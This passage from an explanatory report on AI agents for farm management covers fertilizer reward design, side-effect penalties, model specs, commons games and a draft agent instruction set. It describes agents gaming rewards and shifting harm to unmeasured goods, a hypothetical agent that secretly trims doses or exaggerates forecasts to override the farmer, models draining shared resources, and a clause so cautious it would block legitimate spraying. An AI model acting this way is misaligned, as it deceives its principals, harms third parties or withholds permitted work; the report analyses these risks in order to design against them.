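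In 2026, Gui and colleagues instead wrote the objective into a language model's prompt. A model trained only on yield, and allowed to reason before acting, did better than the untrained model on profit, water and nutrient objectives. A farmer might therefore be able to change such an agent's priorities by editing a sentence in the prompt, but the agent would still need the right data. In a related test, the agent's score fell from at least 4.4 to 0.94 when the researchers withheld soil nutrient and moisture readings.

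### Wheat at Lelystad

*Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared four rewards for agents fertilizing winter wheat at Lelystad in the Netherlands. Each week an agent could apply 0 to 80 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, in steps of 10. The agents trained on randomly generated weather and a single soil type, and the researchers tested them on real weather from 39 seasons.

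Two indicators describe what happens to the nitrogen:

efficiency = nitrogen in the grain / nitrogen supplied

surplus = nitrogen supplied − nitrogen in the grain

The nitrogen supply includes seed, fertiliser and nitrogen that falls from the air. Following a European expert panel, the researchers aimed for a nitrogen use efficiency between 0.5 and 0.9. Below that range nitrogen is wasted, and above it there is a risk of soil mining, in which crops use up the soil's own nitrogen. They also aimed for a nitrogen surplus of 0 to 40 kilograms per hectare, where the upper limit is half the panel's maximum of 80.

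The efficiency agent's reward was

R = E × S + Y

E and S equal 1 when efficiency and surplus are within their targets and shrink the further they fall outside. Y is the yield on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, counted only if the season meets both targets. Standard Dutch practice, with an efficiency of 0.78 and a surplus of 52.6, has E = 1, S = 0.87 and Y = 0, for a total of 0.87. Cutting its surplus to 40 would raise the total to nearly 2. The agent therefore has a strong reason to reach the targets before it pursues yield.

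The three rival agents used rewards from earlier studies. One used CropGym's formula for extra yield. Another subtracted fertiliser and five times the nitrogen leached, as Tao and colleagues had done. The third used the money earned from wheat minus the cost of fertiliser.

All four agents had to keep to four applications a season and fertilise only between the crop's emergence and flowering. The rivals also had limits on efficiency and surplus, since their rewards did not mention these. An adaptive penalty enforced the limits during training:

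new penalty = old penalty + step size × average violation

If an agent keeps breaking a limit, the penalty grows until the agent no longer gains by breaking it. A second neural network predicts future violations, so the agent can learn which decisions lead to them.

The median results per hectare were:

| Agent | Yield (t) | Efficiency | Surplus (kg) | Nitrogen applied (kg) | Nitrogen lost (kg) | Profit (€) |
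|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency reward | 9.43 | 0.87 | 27.2 | 190 | 42.6 | 1,440 |
| Extra-yield reward | 9.61 | 0.79 | 50.2 | 210 | 47.9 | 1,460 |
| Yield and nitrogen-loss reward | 9.05 | 1.07 | −11.1 | 140 | 34.8 | 1,390 |
| Money reward | 9.93 | 0.61 | 120.4 | 290 | 46.3 | 1,490 |
| Standard practice | 9.61 | 0.78 | 52.6 | 220 | 45.0 | 1,490 |
| Planner with perfect foresight | 9.73 | 0.83 | 39.9 | 202 | 37.6 | 1,490 |

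Only the efficiency agent met both targets in its median season without knowing the weather in advance. Its efficiency still exceeded 0.9 in 10 of the 39 years, whereas standard practice never exceeded that level. The planner with perfect foresight earned as much as standard practice while staying within both targets. Much of the apparent conflict between profit and surplus on this soil therefore comes from not knowing the weather.

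The adaptive penalty kept the efficiency and extra-yield agents within the limits on the number and timing of applications. It did not keep the rival agents within the limits on efficiency and surplus, which depend on a whole season of weather and growth, because the second network could not predict when those limits would be violated. Baja and colleagues conclude that putting these indicators into the reward gives a stronger learning signal.

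The timing limit also stopped agents from applying fertiliser just before harvest, when it could do little for the grain. In early experiments, they had done this after holding fertiliser back to raise their efficiency.

An agent that has learned the right objective on one farm can still pollute on another. The efficiency agent did worse on soils unlike the one it was trained on. On coarse, sandy soil, its yield fell to 7.73 tonnes, compared with 8.54 under standard practice, and its surplus rose to 54.9 kilograms, above the limit. It lost 95.7 kilograms of nitrogen, slightly less than standard practice, but the planner with perfect foresight lost only 59.3. On fine clay, its median results met both targets, but its surplus varied widely and it scored lower overall than standard practice.

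### Nitrogen that goes somewhere else

The agent penalised for nitrogen loss reduced that loss to the lowest level in the table. It did so by applying so little fertiliser that the wheat removed more nitrogen than the field received. The damage moved to a good the reward left out, as the theorem on omitted attributes would suggest.

Surplus is an incomplete measure too, because it doesn't subtract the nitrogen that leaches or escapes into the air. Subtracting each median loss from the median surplus gives a rough balance for the soil and straw. This is about +8 kilograms per hectare for standard practice, −15 for the efficiency agent and −46 for the loss agent. The efficiency agent may therefore also slowly deplete the soil, even though it meets both targets.

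None of the agents would experience the result. Each simulation lasts one season, and the next begins with whatever soil the researchers specify.

Much of the loss also came from nitrogen that was in the ground before the agent did anything. When the researchers started the season with 5 kilograms per hectare in the soil, the efficiency agent lost 11.7 kilograms. When they started with 100, it lost 72.8, although it applied 190 in both cases. A farmer could sow a cover crop in autumn to take up some of that nitrate, but the agent could only apply fertiliser.

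Nitrogen can also escape as nitrous oxide, which soil microbes produce, especially in moist soil. Keeping nitrate out of the groundwater can leave more of it for the microbes. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties*, trained maize agents with three different penalties and tested each on the 2012 season in Michigan:

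| Penalty on | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching | 11,190 | 0.0009 | 0.314 |
| Nitrous oxide | 10,549 | 0.21 | 0.223 |
| Both | 11,305 | 0.175 | 0.251 |

Each agent penalised for a single pollutant had the lowest figure for that pollutant and the highest for the other. These results cover only one simulated season per agent. The training was also imperfect, since the agent penalised for leaching alone would have scored about 1,307 on the reward that penalised both pollutants, while the agent trained on that reward scored 1,272.

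A larger test with warmer weather, averaged over 300 simulated seasons per case, gave a similar result. Fields managed by agents retrained for the warmer weather leached much less nitrate than those managed by an agent that kept its original strategy, but they emitted more nitrous oxide, even though the reward penalised both. The researchers suggest that the agents gained more reward by using less fertiliser and water and reducing nitrate leaching than they lost through the nitrous oxide penalty.

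The gas figures are uncertain. gym-DSSAT could not forecast nitrous oxide, so the team built a model from 919 field measurements. The model explained about 65 per cent of the variation. All the measurements came from land that had received 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, so the team had to extrapolate to other doses.

### A weight or a limit

Suppose a wheat farmer can choose among four doses of nitrogen. Nitrogen costs €1 a kilogram, and the developer sets a penalty of €5 for each kilogram of nitrate leached. The figures are per hectare:

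| Nitrogen (kg) | Yield (kg) | Leached (kg) | Profit, wheat at €0.20/kg | After penalty | Profit, wheat at €0.30/kg | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8,000 | 15 | €1,480 | €1,405 | €2,280 | €2,205 |
| 160 | 8,800 | 25 | €1,600 | **€1,475** | €2,480 | €2,355 |
| 200 | 9,300 | 40 | €1,660 | €1,460 | €2,590 | **€2,390** |
| 240 | 9,400 | 60 | €1,640 | €1,340 | €2,580 | €2,280 |

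Without a penalty, the agent applies 200 kilograms at either wheat price. The penalty reduces this to 160 when wheat is cheap but has no effect when wheat is expensive. A limit of 30 kilograms on leaching would keep the agent at 160 in both cases and cost the farmer €60 or €110 of profit, depending on the wheat price.

If €5 is a good estimate of the harm, the weighted agent is right to accept more leaching when wheat is worth more. But if the village's water becomes unsafe at 30 kilograms, the agent is wrong to let leaching pass that point, because a high wheat price does not make nitrate safer to drink. The limit, however, gives the agent no reason to cut leaching from 25 kilograms to 15, even if that costs almost nothing.

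An adaptive penalty could find the right weight for the limit without the developer having to know it. In this example the penalty would rise until it passed €4 with cheap wheat, or about €7.30 with expensive wheat, and the agent would then switch to 160 kilograms. But the agent would have to retrain when prices changed, and even then it would only have learned to avoid violations. A separate program that blocks excessive doses, like the irrigation cap in *Mímir*, works whatever the agent has learned.

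A limit must also specify the period it covers. If the 160-kilogram dose leaches 10 kilograms a year in three years out of four and 70 in a wet one, the average is 25 kilograms a year, but the village still gets badly polluted water in the wet year.

Developers can use a weight and a limit together. In their water objective, Gui and colleagues penalize the first 500 millimetres of irrigation by a tenth of a reference harvest and the next 250 by more than half a harvest. The steeper penalty works almost like a limit, although an agent could still irrigate beyond 500 millimetres if the gain were large enough.

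### Goods missing from the simulator

Both approaches require a number for each ecological good. gym-DSSAT calculates 28 variables, including leaf area, soil moisture and nitrate leaching, but none for earthworms, bees or orchids. A developer could add an orchid term to the reward, but the simulator could not calculate how drainage affected the orchids.

Even the variables DSSAT includes are reliable only under familiar conditions. Wang and colleagues warn in their Iowa study that the model may underestimate leaching in severe drought, because nitrate can still escape through cracks in the soil or during occasional storms. It also cannot predict flood damage, so they did not test wetter weather.

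Some measurements that are free in a simulator cost money on a farm. *To Measure or Not* (2025) charges its agent for measurements, but an agent can buy only those its designers have listed. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for ways to protect goods that nobody has listed.

### Penalties for changing the environment

One idea is to penalise the agent for side effects in general. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a version called relative reachability in 2018. It compares what someone could still bring about after the agent's action with what they could have brought about otherwise:

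penalty = average over all states s of max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

R₀(s) is how easily someone could reach state s without the agent's action, and R₁(s) is how easily they could reach it after the action. Each ranges from 1 for the present state to 0 for an unreachable one, and is lower the longer the state takes to reach.

Suppose land can be in two states, a wet meadow or a drained wheat field. Draining the meadow takes one year, restoring it takes 50, and a state's reachability falls by 5 per cent for each year needed to reach it. Before drainage, the meadow has a reachability of 1 and the field 0.95. Afterwards, the field has a reachability of 1 and the meadow only 0.08. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across the two states. The meadow loses 0.92 and the field loses nothing, so the penalty is 0.46. Mowing the meadow would incur almost no penalty, because the grass grows back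 within weeks.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures goals instead of states. The agent has a set of extra goals and estimates how well it could achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing. It then pays a penalty for every difference:

penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal i from then on. In small grid worlds, the method avoided several harmful side effects even when the researchers chose the extra goals at random. On a farm, draining the meadow would greatly change how well the agent could grow orchids or clean water, so the method would penalize this even if the owner had asked for neither.

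Neither method requires a price for the orchid, which is an advantage over using a shadow price. But the agent's model must still distinguish a meadow with orchids from one without. A random goal defined over soil moisture and crop weight would not protect the orchids, because neither variable shows whether they are present.

### Doing nothing on a farm

Each penalty compares the agent's action with a baseline, which is hard to choose on farmland. If the baseline is the land on the day the agent started, the agent has a reason to resist changes that it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it. Similarly, a farming agent might clear young trees from an abandoned field where the owner wanted woodland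 to return.

The baseline could instead be what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent that neglected a hay meadow would then not be penalized for losing its orchids, because a meadow that nobody mows turns into scrub and the orchids would disappear under the baseline too.

Continuing established management, such as the usual rotation and the July hay cut, would be a more suitable baseline for farmland. But established management may itself be causing harm. In Punjab, for example, an agent measured against a baseline of current pumping would incur no penalty for continuing to lower the water table. The owner, and perhaps a public body, would need to review the baseline and remove practices that should not continue.

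Whether these penalties would block restoration depends on their form. Suppose the meadow has already become a wheat field and the agent proposes blocking the drains to restore it. Wheat's reachability would fall from 1 to 0.95, and the meadow's would rise slightly. Relative reachability ignores gains, so the penalty is only 0.025, about an eighteenth of the penalty for drainage.

Standard attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. If reopening a blocked stream raised the agent's ability to support fish from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent would receive the same penalty as for an equal loss. Penalizing gains makes sense for an agent that might be gathering power, but it is a poor rule for repairing land. A developer could penalize only losses or exempt restoration that the owner has approved. The exemption needs care, because a drainage contractor could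 also describe draining land as restoring farmland.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Another approach, from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), is to treat the reward a developer writes as evidence about what the developer wants, rather than as a complete statement of it. Developers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, so it gives little evidence of what they want in new ones.

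In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer's maps contain no lava, so the reward does not account for it. When the robot later encounters lava, it considers which true objectives could have led the designer to write that reward. Some of them make lava harmless and others make it terrible, so the robot goes around it. In symbols,

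P(true objective | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true objective) × P(true objective)

Suppose a developer writes a profit reward for ordinary arable fields, and the agent then finds a wet meadow that it could drain for $2,000 a year. Before seeing the reward, the agent thought it equally likely that the owner would value the meadow at $5,000 a year or at nothing. An owner of either kind could have accepted a profit reward for fields without meadows, so the chance that this owner cares stays at 50 per cent. Drainage then has an average value of

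0.5 × (2,000 − 5,000) + 0.5 × 2,000 = −$500

and the agent should leave the meadow alone.

The answer changes if the training land included meadows and the developer still rewarded only profit. Suppose a developer would leave meadows out of the reward 10 per cent of the time when the owner cares about them, and 90 per cent of the time when the owner is indifferent. The chance that the owner cares then falls to 10 per cent, and drainage is worth $1,500 on average. A record of the land the developer had in mind is therefore as important to this method as the formula.

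Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent plans more cautiously than one that uses these averages, because it gives great weight to the worst plausible objective. This caution would protect the meadow in both cases, but it could also stop the agent from trying a new crop or restoring a wetland, since the original reward covered neither. The agent must also start with the possibility that orchids matter, because inference can't give weight to a good that appears in none of the objectives it considers.

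The method also infers only what the developer or owner wanted. If the farmer does not care about the village's well, an agent that infers the farmer's wishes perfectly will give it no weight either.

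## Writing the agent's instructions: when to act, ask or refuse

Agents built on language models take much of their direction from written instructions, so a developer can tell the farm's agent to protect the village's well even if the farmer has no interest in it. The developer can also leave the well to the farmer and the law, and people disagree about which choice is right.

### The owner, the neighbours or the land itself

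One view is that the agent should do what the owner asks within the law and leave wider harms to legislators. The best argument for this is that a software company lacks the authority to decide how land is used. Farmers own the land and bear the losses from mistakes on it, and legislators answer to voters. The company doesn't own the land, bear those losses or answer to voters, yet its model might run on thousands of farms. A slight bias toward hedgerows in the model's recommendations would then affect land use much as a law would, without any legislature having approved it.

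The main objection is that the law often doesn't prohibit the harm. The US Clean Water Act largely exempts runoff from fields, and the Des Moines water utility's lawsuit over nitrate failed, so an agent could obey every law in Iowa and still help pollute the city's rivers.

Others think the agent should also give weight to affected parties. The villagers can't instruct the agent and may not learn of the drainage until their water changes. We would expect a hired farm manager to consider a neighbour's well before digging, even if no law required it. But it is hard to say how much weight the villagers should get, or who else counts as affected, since that could include people abroad who buy wheat. A farmer who suspects the agent of working for the neighbours may also stop telling it things or switch to a more obedient product, which would leave the well less protected than before.

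A third position is that nature matters in its own right. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, later Richard Sylvan, imagined the last person on Earth destroying every remaining plant and animal before dying. The act harms no other human, but most people feel it is wrong. If they are right, losing the orchids could matter even if nobody ever visited the meadow.

Nature has no single interest for an agent to serve. Mowing the meadow favours orchids over willow scrub, and controlling foxes favours lapwings. Someone has to choose, and an agent acting for nature would choose according to preferences it learned in training. When New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, it kept that choice with people by providing for two human representatives to speak for the river.

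An agent could impose its own ecological preferences without refusing an order. It might trim each nitrogen dose by a tenth, or exaggerate the risk of flooding so that the farmer keeps the meadow wet. The farmer could not correct a decision the agent had not disclosed, and would be wrong to trust its forecasts afterwards. The agent could also be mistaken about the ecology, since a language model that knows a great deal about wetlands may still know very little about this meadow.

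These positions conflict more over what the agent should do than over what it should tell the farmer. Even someone who puts the owner first can accept a warning about the well, because a farmer needs to know about possible harm to neighbours. It therefore seems reasonable to give the agent a strong duty to tell the farmer about effects on other people and wildlife, but to restrict its actions on their behalf mainly through publicly agreed rules.

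### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

A farm agent usually runs on a general-purpose model that its developer has already trained to follow certain principles. Several developers publish these principles, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation and care bear directly on affected parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care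 includes attending to the circumstances of the people it affects.

Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, however. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. OpenAI wants the models to follow a chain of command running from OpenAI through developers to users, even where some people would dislike the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the attitude as warning people about a bad decision but letting them make it.

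OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required a model to raise harmful side effects, particularly irreversible ones, with the user before acting, and to prefer methods that are easy to reverse. This was a root-level principle, so neither developers nor users could override it. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version makes it a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. A farmer could therefore tell an agent to stop raising side effects, and the agent would normally comply.

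One related rule kept root-level status. Unless explicitly told otherwise, a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. This matters for farm agents because developers try them out in simulators, and an agent that mistook a real drainage order for an exercise could do permanent damage.

In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to harm third parties on behalf of the person it works for, and to weigh how severe and reversible a harm would be. It also lists the welfare of non-human beings among the things that can matter. Before a potentially destructive action, Claude should consider pausing for human confirmation. But Anthropic distinguishes between causing harm and failing to prevent it, and discourages Claude from stepping in to stop harms it hasn't been asked to address.

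Most of this relies on judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but reserves them for a few extreme cases, such as help with biological weapons, because people can apply rules badly in situations the writers did not foresee. Nitrate in a village well is far less extreme. A general model under either company's principles would probably warn the farmer about draining the meadow and then help to do it, so any stricter limit has to come from the farm's own instructions.

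### Fishing from a shared lake

Researchers have tested whether capable models hold back without being told to, using games in which several agents share one resource. The best known is GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), with scenarios about a fishing lake, a pasture and a river that factories pollute.

In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, and the game ends early if fewer than 5 tonnes are left. The instructions encourage neither greed nor restraint.

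The agents can catch up to half the lake each month without shrinking the next month's stock, which is 10 tonnes each when the lake is full. If each agent takes 12 tonnes a month instead, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with the same model playing all five agents. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs across the three settings. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent, and most models never succeeded. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit, the GPT-4o group's success rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

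*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishing game with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year every time, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini ruined the lake in a month. GPT-4o-mini also lasted the year once the prompt included a sentence stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be fewer fish next month. Piatti's team had introduced this prompt as a form of moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable catch, so part of the improvement may come from having that number.

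In mixed groups, the outcome depended on which model was in the majority. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could talk a single GPT-4o-mini agent into fishing less, and the lake survived. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, it survived in one run out of three. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed in the first month, before talking could help.

### Scarcity and larger groups

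Newer models also overuse resources when there isn't enough for everyone. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four language-model agents each run a household that shared an energy reserve with the others. The instructions told each agent to keep its own electricity running. They mentioned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply, but didn't ask the agents to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate.

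Before contributions, the reserve refills each round by

refill = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r its rate of renewal. With K at 60 kilowatt-hours and r at 0.611, the refill is greatest when the reserve is half full, at about 9.2 kilowatt-hours. It drops to 6.9 when 15 are left and to 2.8 when 5 are left, so overuse makes recovery slower and slower.

The households needed a total of 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. When the reserve could replace at least that much per round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy. When it could replace only 9.2, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, each lasting 24 rounds. They could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus, and a computed plan that did so kept the reserve healthy. More reasoning effort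 greatly reduced Gemini's overuse but made no significant difference to the other two models.

Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models wrote strategies as programs, which the researchers could run in groups of up to 256. The researchers prompted the models for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. In each round of the shared-resource game, a player takes either half or all of an equal share of the remaining stock.

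Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever was earning more. In groups of four, the users reached 91 per cent of the best possible welfare. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare fell to 15 per cent. Farmers who pump from one aquifer and copy the settings of their richest neighbour could create the same pressure towards selfish strategies, though unlike the simulated users they can talk to each other.

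Letting agents make their own rules helps less than one might expect. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents in a version of the fishing game proposed laws as short programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the group lasted without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though the gain was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, the share rose only from zero to 2.5 per cent.

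Many of the models in the 2026 studies were small, cheap versions, so stronger ones may do better. But every agent in these games needed the resource later and so had a selfish reason to protect it. The farm's agent has no such reason to protect the village's water, so its instructions should state any limit that matters rather than rely on the model's restraint.

### A draft for the example farm

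The following instructions would suit the example farm, although the figures are only illustrative.

1. Fixed limits: Apply no fertiliser or pesticide within 6 metres of the stream, and no pesticide where the current protected-species map forbids it. No message from the farmer can change these limits. If the map or the file of legal rules is missing or out of date, do not spray or fertilise.
2. Acting alone: On the arable fields, carry out the season plan that the farmer has approved. Apply at most 60 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare at a time and 180 in a season, and pump no more water than the farm's licence allows.
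3. Asking first: Get the farmer's approval for anything outside the plan, for any work in the meadow, hedges or ditches, and for anything likely to affect other people's water, land or health.
4. Stating gaps: In every request for approval, name the ecological goods you could not assess, who would bear a loss, and when it might appear. Put this beside the profit estimate.
5. Irreversible actions: Do not carry out or order an irreversible action, such as draining wet ground. If unsure, treat the action as irreversible.
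6. Open disagreement: You may object or decline, but never alter a dose, a record or a forecast to get a result the farmer has not chosen.

Clause 1 leaves nothing to judgement so that inspectors and farmers can predict how it will apply. A separate program should enforce it, as with the irrigation cap in *Mímir*, because a model can misread its instructions. Much of the information it needs already exists. Farmers who receive European Union subsidies must normally keep fertiliser and pesticide at least 3 metres from watercourses, and the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes maps of areas where it restricts certain pesticides to protect endangered species. A legal minimum may still be too weak for this stream, so five more clauses follow.

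Clause 2 uses seasonal totals because, in the resource games, catches that looked modest emptied a lake. The agent should also see the current level of the groundwater it pumps. In a competitive game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents that knew the state of their shared biosphere depleted it less.

Clause 4 specifies when a loss might appear because approvers can overlook delayed effects. Rehm asked language-model voters to consider versions of a law that would expel a member of their group. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would come later and the preview did not show it. A gap remained even when voters could read the full program. Those voters were models, but a busy farmer could also approve a drainage plan whose summary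 mentions wheat next summer and omits nitrate in ten years.

Clause 5 has this default because waiting is valuable while the farmer can still learn what the meadow does. Clause 6 lets the agent have a view about the land but not act on it in secret.

Trying the draft on particular requests can expose gaps in the wording. A developer would have to test separately whether a given model would obey it, first in a simulator and then under supervision.

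### A routine dose of nitrogen

In April the farmer asks for the usual 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare on the wheat beside the stream. The field has already had 100, so this brings the total to 150, which is within the seasonal limit. The agent spreads the fertiliser without asking and keeps 6 metres from the water. If the field runs along the stream for 400 metres, the unfertilised strip covers 0.24 hectares and reduces the nitrogen used by 12 kilograms.

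Clause 3 is hard to apply because it requires approval for anything "likely to affect other people's water", and some nitrogen from almost any dose may eventually reach the groundwater. An agent that reads the clause strictly will ask every time, and the farmer will soon approve without looking. Under a looser reading, it could spread fertiliser the day before a storm without asking.

A measurable trigger would work better. For example, the agent could postpone nitrogen when the forecast shows more than 20 millimetres of rain within 48 hours or when the field drains are already running. This rule is still crude, because 19 millimetres of rain on soaked soil can wash out more nitrate than 21 millimetres on dry soil. The agent should also check each day's actions together, not only one at a time.

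### Aphids on a Sunday

In June, aphids spread through 12 hectares of flowering beans while the farmer is on a long flight. The agent estimates that waiting until Tuesday will cost $3,000. The season plan includes a suitable insecticide, but the protected-species map shows that it can't be used on the 3 hectares nearest the meadow.

The agent must leave those 3 hectares alone, which costs about $750 if the damage is spread evenly. Even if the map is wrong, the agent must follow it until the authority corrects it.

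For the other 9 hectares, the draft's clauses conflict. Clause 2 allows the spraying because it is in the plan. Clause 3 seems to require approval because a neighbour keeps bees nearby, but it doesn't cover what to do when nobody answers. Clause 5 is a bigger problem because it tells the agent to treat doubtful cases as irreversible. Spraying can help resistant aphids spread, which may be impossible to undo, so the agent might never spray at all.

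Clause 5 should therefore apply only when there is a specific reason to expect lasting damage to a habitat, a water source or a local population. The season plan can better handle resistance by limiting how often the agent may use each type of insecticide.

An exception for emergencies would be risky, because an agent scored on yield could learn to call every infestation urgent. The farmer could instead agree on an emergency plan in winter. It would name the pest, the number of aphids per plant that justifies treatment, the product, and the largest area the agent may spray. It would allow spraying only in the evening, after the bees have stopped flying, and name an agronomist who can approve anything outside the plan when the farmer is away. With such a plan, the agent could treat the 9 hectares on Sunday night.

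### An order to drain the meadow

In September the farmer tells the agent to book a contractor to drain the meadow, which would bring in $2,000 a year. Clause 5 stops the agent from placing the order. It replies with the expected profit and a list of what it could not assess: how much nitrate the meadow removes, how many bees nest there and what losing 140 flowering orchids would mean. It adds that the village would bear any harm to the well, which might not appear for ten years.

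The farmer reads this and still wants the meadow drained, but the draft does not specify whether the farmer's approval lifts the ban. If it does, clause 5 adds almost nothing to clause 3, and the farmer could destroy the meadow with one careless tap. If it does not, the developer has given software a veto over a landowner's lawful decision.

A delay is a reasonable compromise. The farmer could lift the ban in writing after 30 days, if any legally required permit is in place and the agent has offered a water survey and stated its cost. The agent would then prepare the order, and the farmer would sign it. An absolute refusal would add little protection, because a determined farmer can always phone the contractor. Stopping a lawful drainage scheme should be left to people and public bodies with the authority to do so.

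The wording can also fail when nobody mentions drainage. Suppose the farmer asks the agent to deepen the boundary ditch by 10 centimetres every autumn. Each cut is small and a digger could refill it, but after five years the meadow may be dry. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models must not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. That would stop the agent from asking a contractor to do what it may not do itself. But an agent that considers each autumn separately might not recognise five ditch jobs as one drainage scheme.

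Clause 5 also fails to cover neglect. It applies only to things the agent does, so it would not stop the agent from dropping the July hay cut to save fuel.

Clause 5 should therefore cover both the combined effect of several years' work and the ending of established care. For the ditch, the farmer and the agent's developer could agree on a minimum water level in the meadow and forbid any digging that would take the water below it. To apply that rule, the agent would need a water gauge in the meadow and several years of readings.

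## Measuring ecological results and auditing the agent

The meadow's water gauge is one of the simpler purchases. A perforated pipe and a pressure sensor cost a few hundred dollars, and everyone can agree on what the reading means. Measuring most other ecological goods takes more samples and interpretation, but researchers now have practical methods for several that farms used to ignore.

### What the instruments record

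The costs below are rough and vary by country and supplier.

| Method | What it records | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil cores | Carbon in the top 30 centimetres or deeper | $10–30 per laboratory test, plus digging | Carbon varies greatly within one field |
| Environmental DNA | Species that left traces in water or soil | $100–300 per sample | Poor guide to numbers |
| Sound recorder | Calls of birds, bats and insects | About $100 per device | Misses silent animals |
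| Satellite images | Plant cover, bare soil, standing water | Free at 10-metre resolution | Clouds, and anything small |
| Stream nitrate sensor | Nitrate every few minutes | $15,000–25,000, plus upkeep | Does not identify the source |

A laboratory can accurately measure the carbon in a soil sample, but carbon varies too much across a field for one sample to represent it. Suppose a field holds an average of 60 tonnes of carbon per hectare, individual soil cores differ from that by about 12 tonnes, and cover crops add 0.3 tonnes a year, close to the average that Christopher Poeplau and Axel Don estimated in 2015. After five years the gain is 1.5 tonnes, and a surveyor would need about 1,000 cores on each visit to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. After 20 years the gain is 6 tonnes, and 63 cores are enough. Returning to the same spots reduces the number of cores needed, but a yearly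 carbon figure for one field would still mostly reflect sampling error, so an agent rewarded on it would be rewarded largely for chance.

Environmental DNA comes from the skin, mucus and droppings that animals shed. English ecologists use it to test ponds for great crested newts, a protected species. Jeremy Biggs and colleagues reported in 2015 that professional sampling detected the newts on about 99 per cent of visits to ponds that had them, compared with roughly three-quarters for torchlight counts and for bottle traps. The test does not show whether a pond has two newts or two hundred, so it would miss a steep decline that stopped short of extinction.

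Sound recorders have a similar problem, because 200 lapwing calls could come from one bird or ten. Software such as BirdNET identifies species from the recordings, and a new version may recognise birds that the old one missed. An auditor who compares two years therefore has to run both sets of recordings through the same version, or the farm may appear to have gained species when only the software has changed.

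Satellite images are good for checking whether something is still there. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and the 5-hectare meadow fills roughly 500 of their pixels. That is enough detail to show a lost hedge or a field left bare over winter, but not the loss of 140 orchids.

A nitrate sensor in the stream measures what the village cares about more directly, but the water also carries nitrate from farms upstream. Placing one sensor above the farm and another below it can isolate the farm's contribution, but only if that contribution is large enough to detect. If the stream carries 10 milligrams per litre and each sensor is accurate to within 5 per cent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 0.7 milligrams per litre. A single comparison could not detect a farm that adds 0.3. Averaging many readings helps if the errors are random, but not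 if one sensor slowly drifts.

Monitoring also needs continued funding. In 2023 Iowa's legislature withdrew money that had supported the University of Iowa's network of stream nitrate sensors, and Polk County later contributed funds to keep it running.

### What an agent buys when each reading has a price

*To Measure or Not* simulates a Dutch wheat season in which an agent chooses a nitrogen dose each week and decides which of six readings to buy. One reading is a random number, included to test whether the agent would learn to ignore it. The score is the growth in yield minus the cost of fertiliser, a small charge for each trip to the field, and the price of the readings, all in kilograms of wheat.

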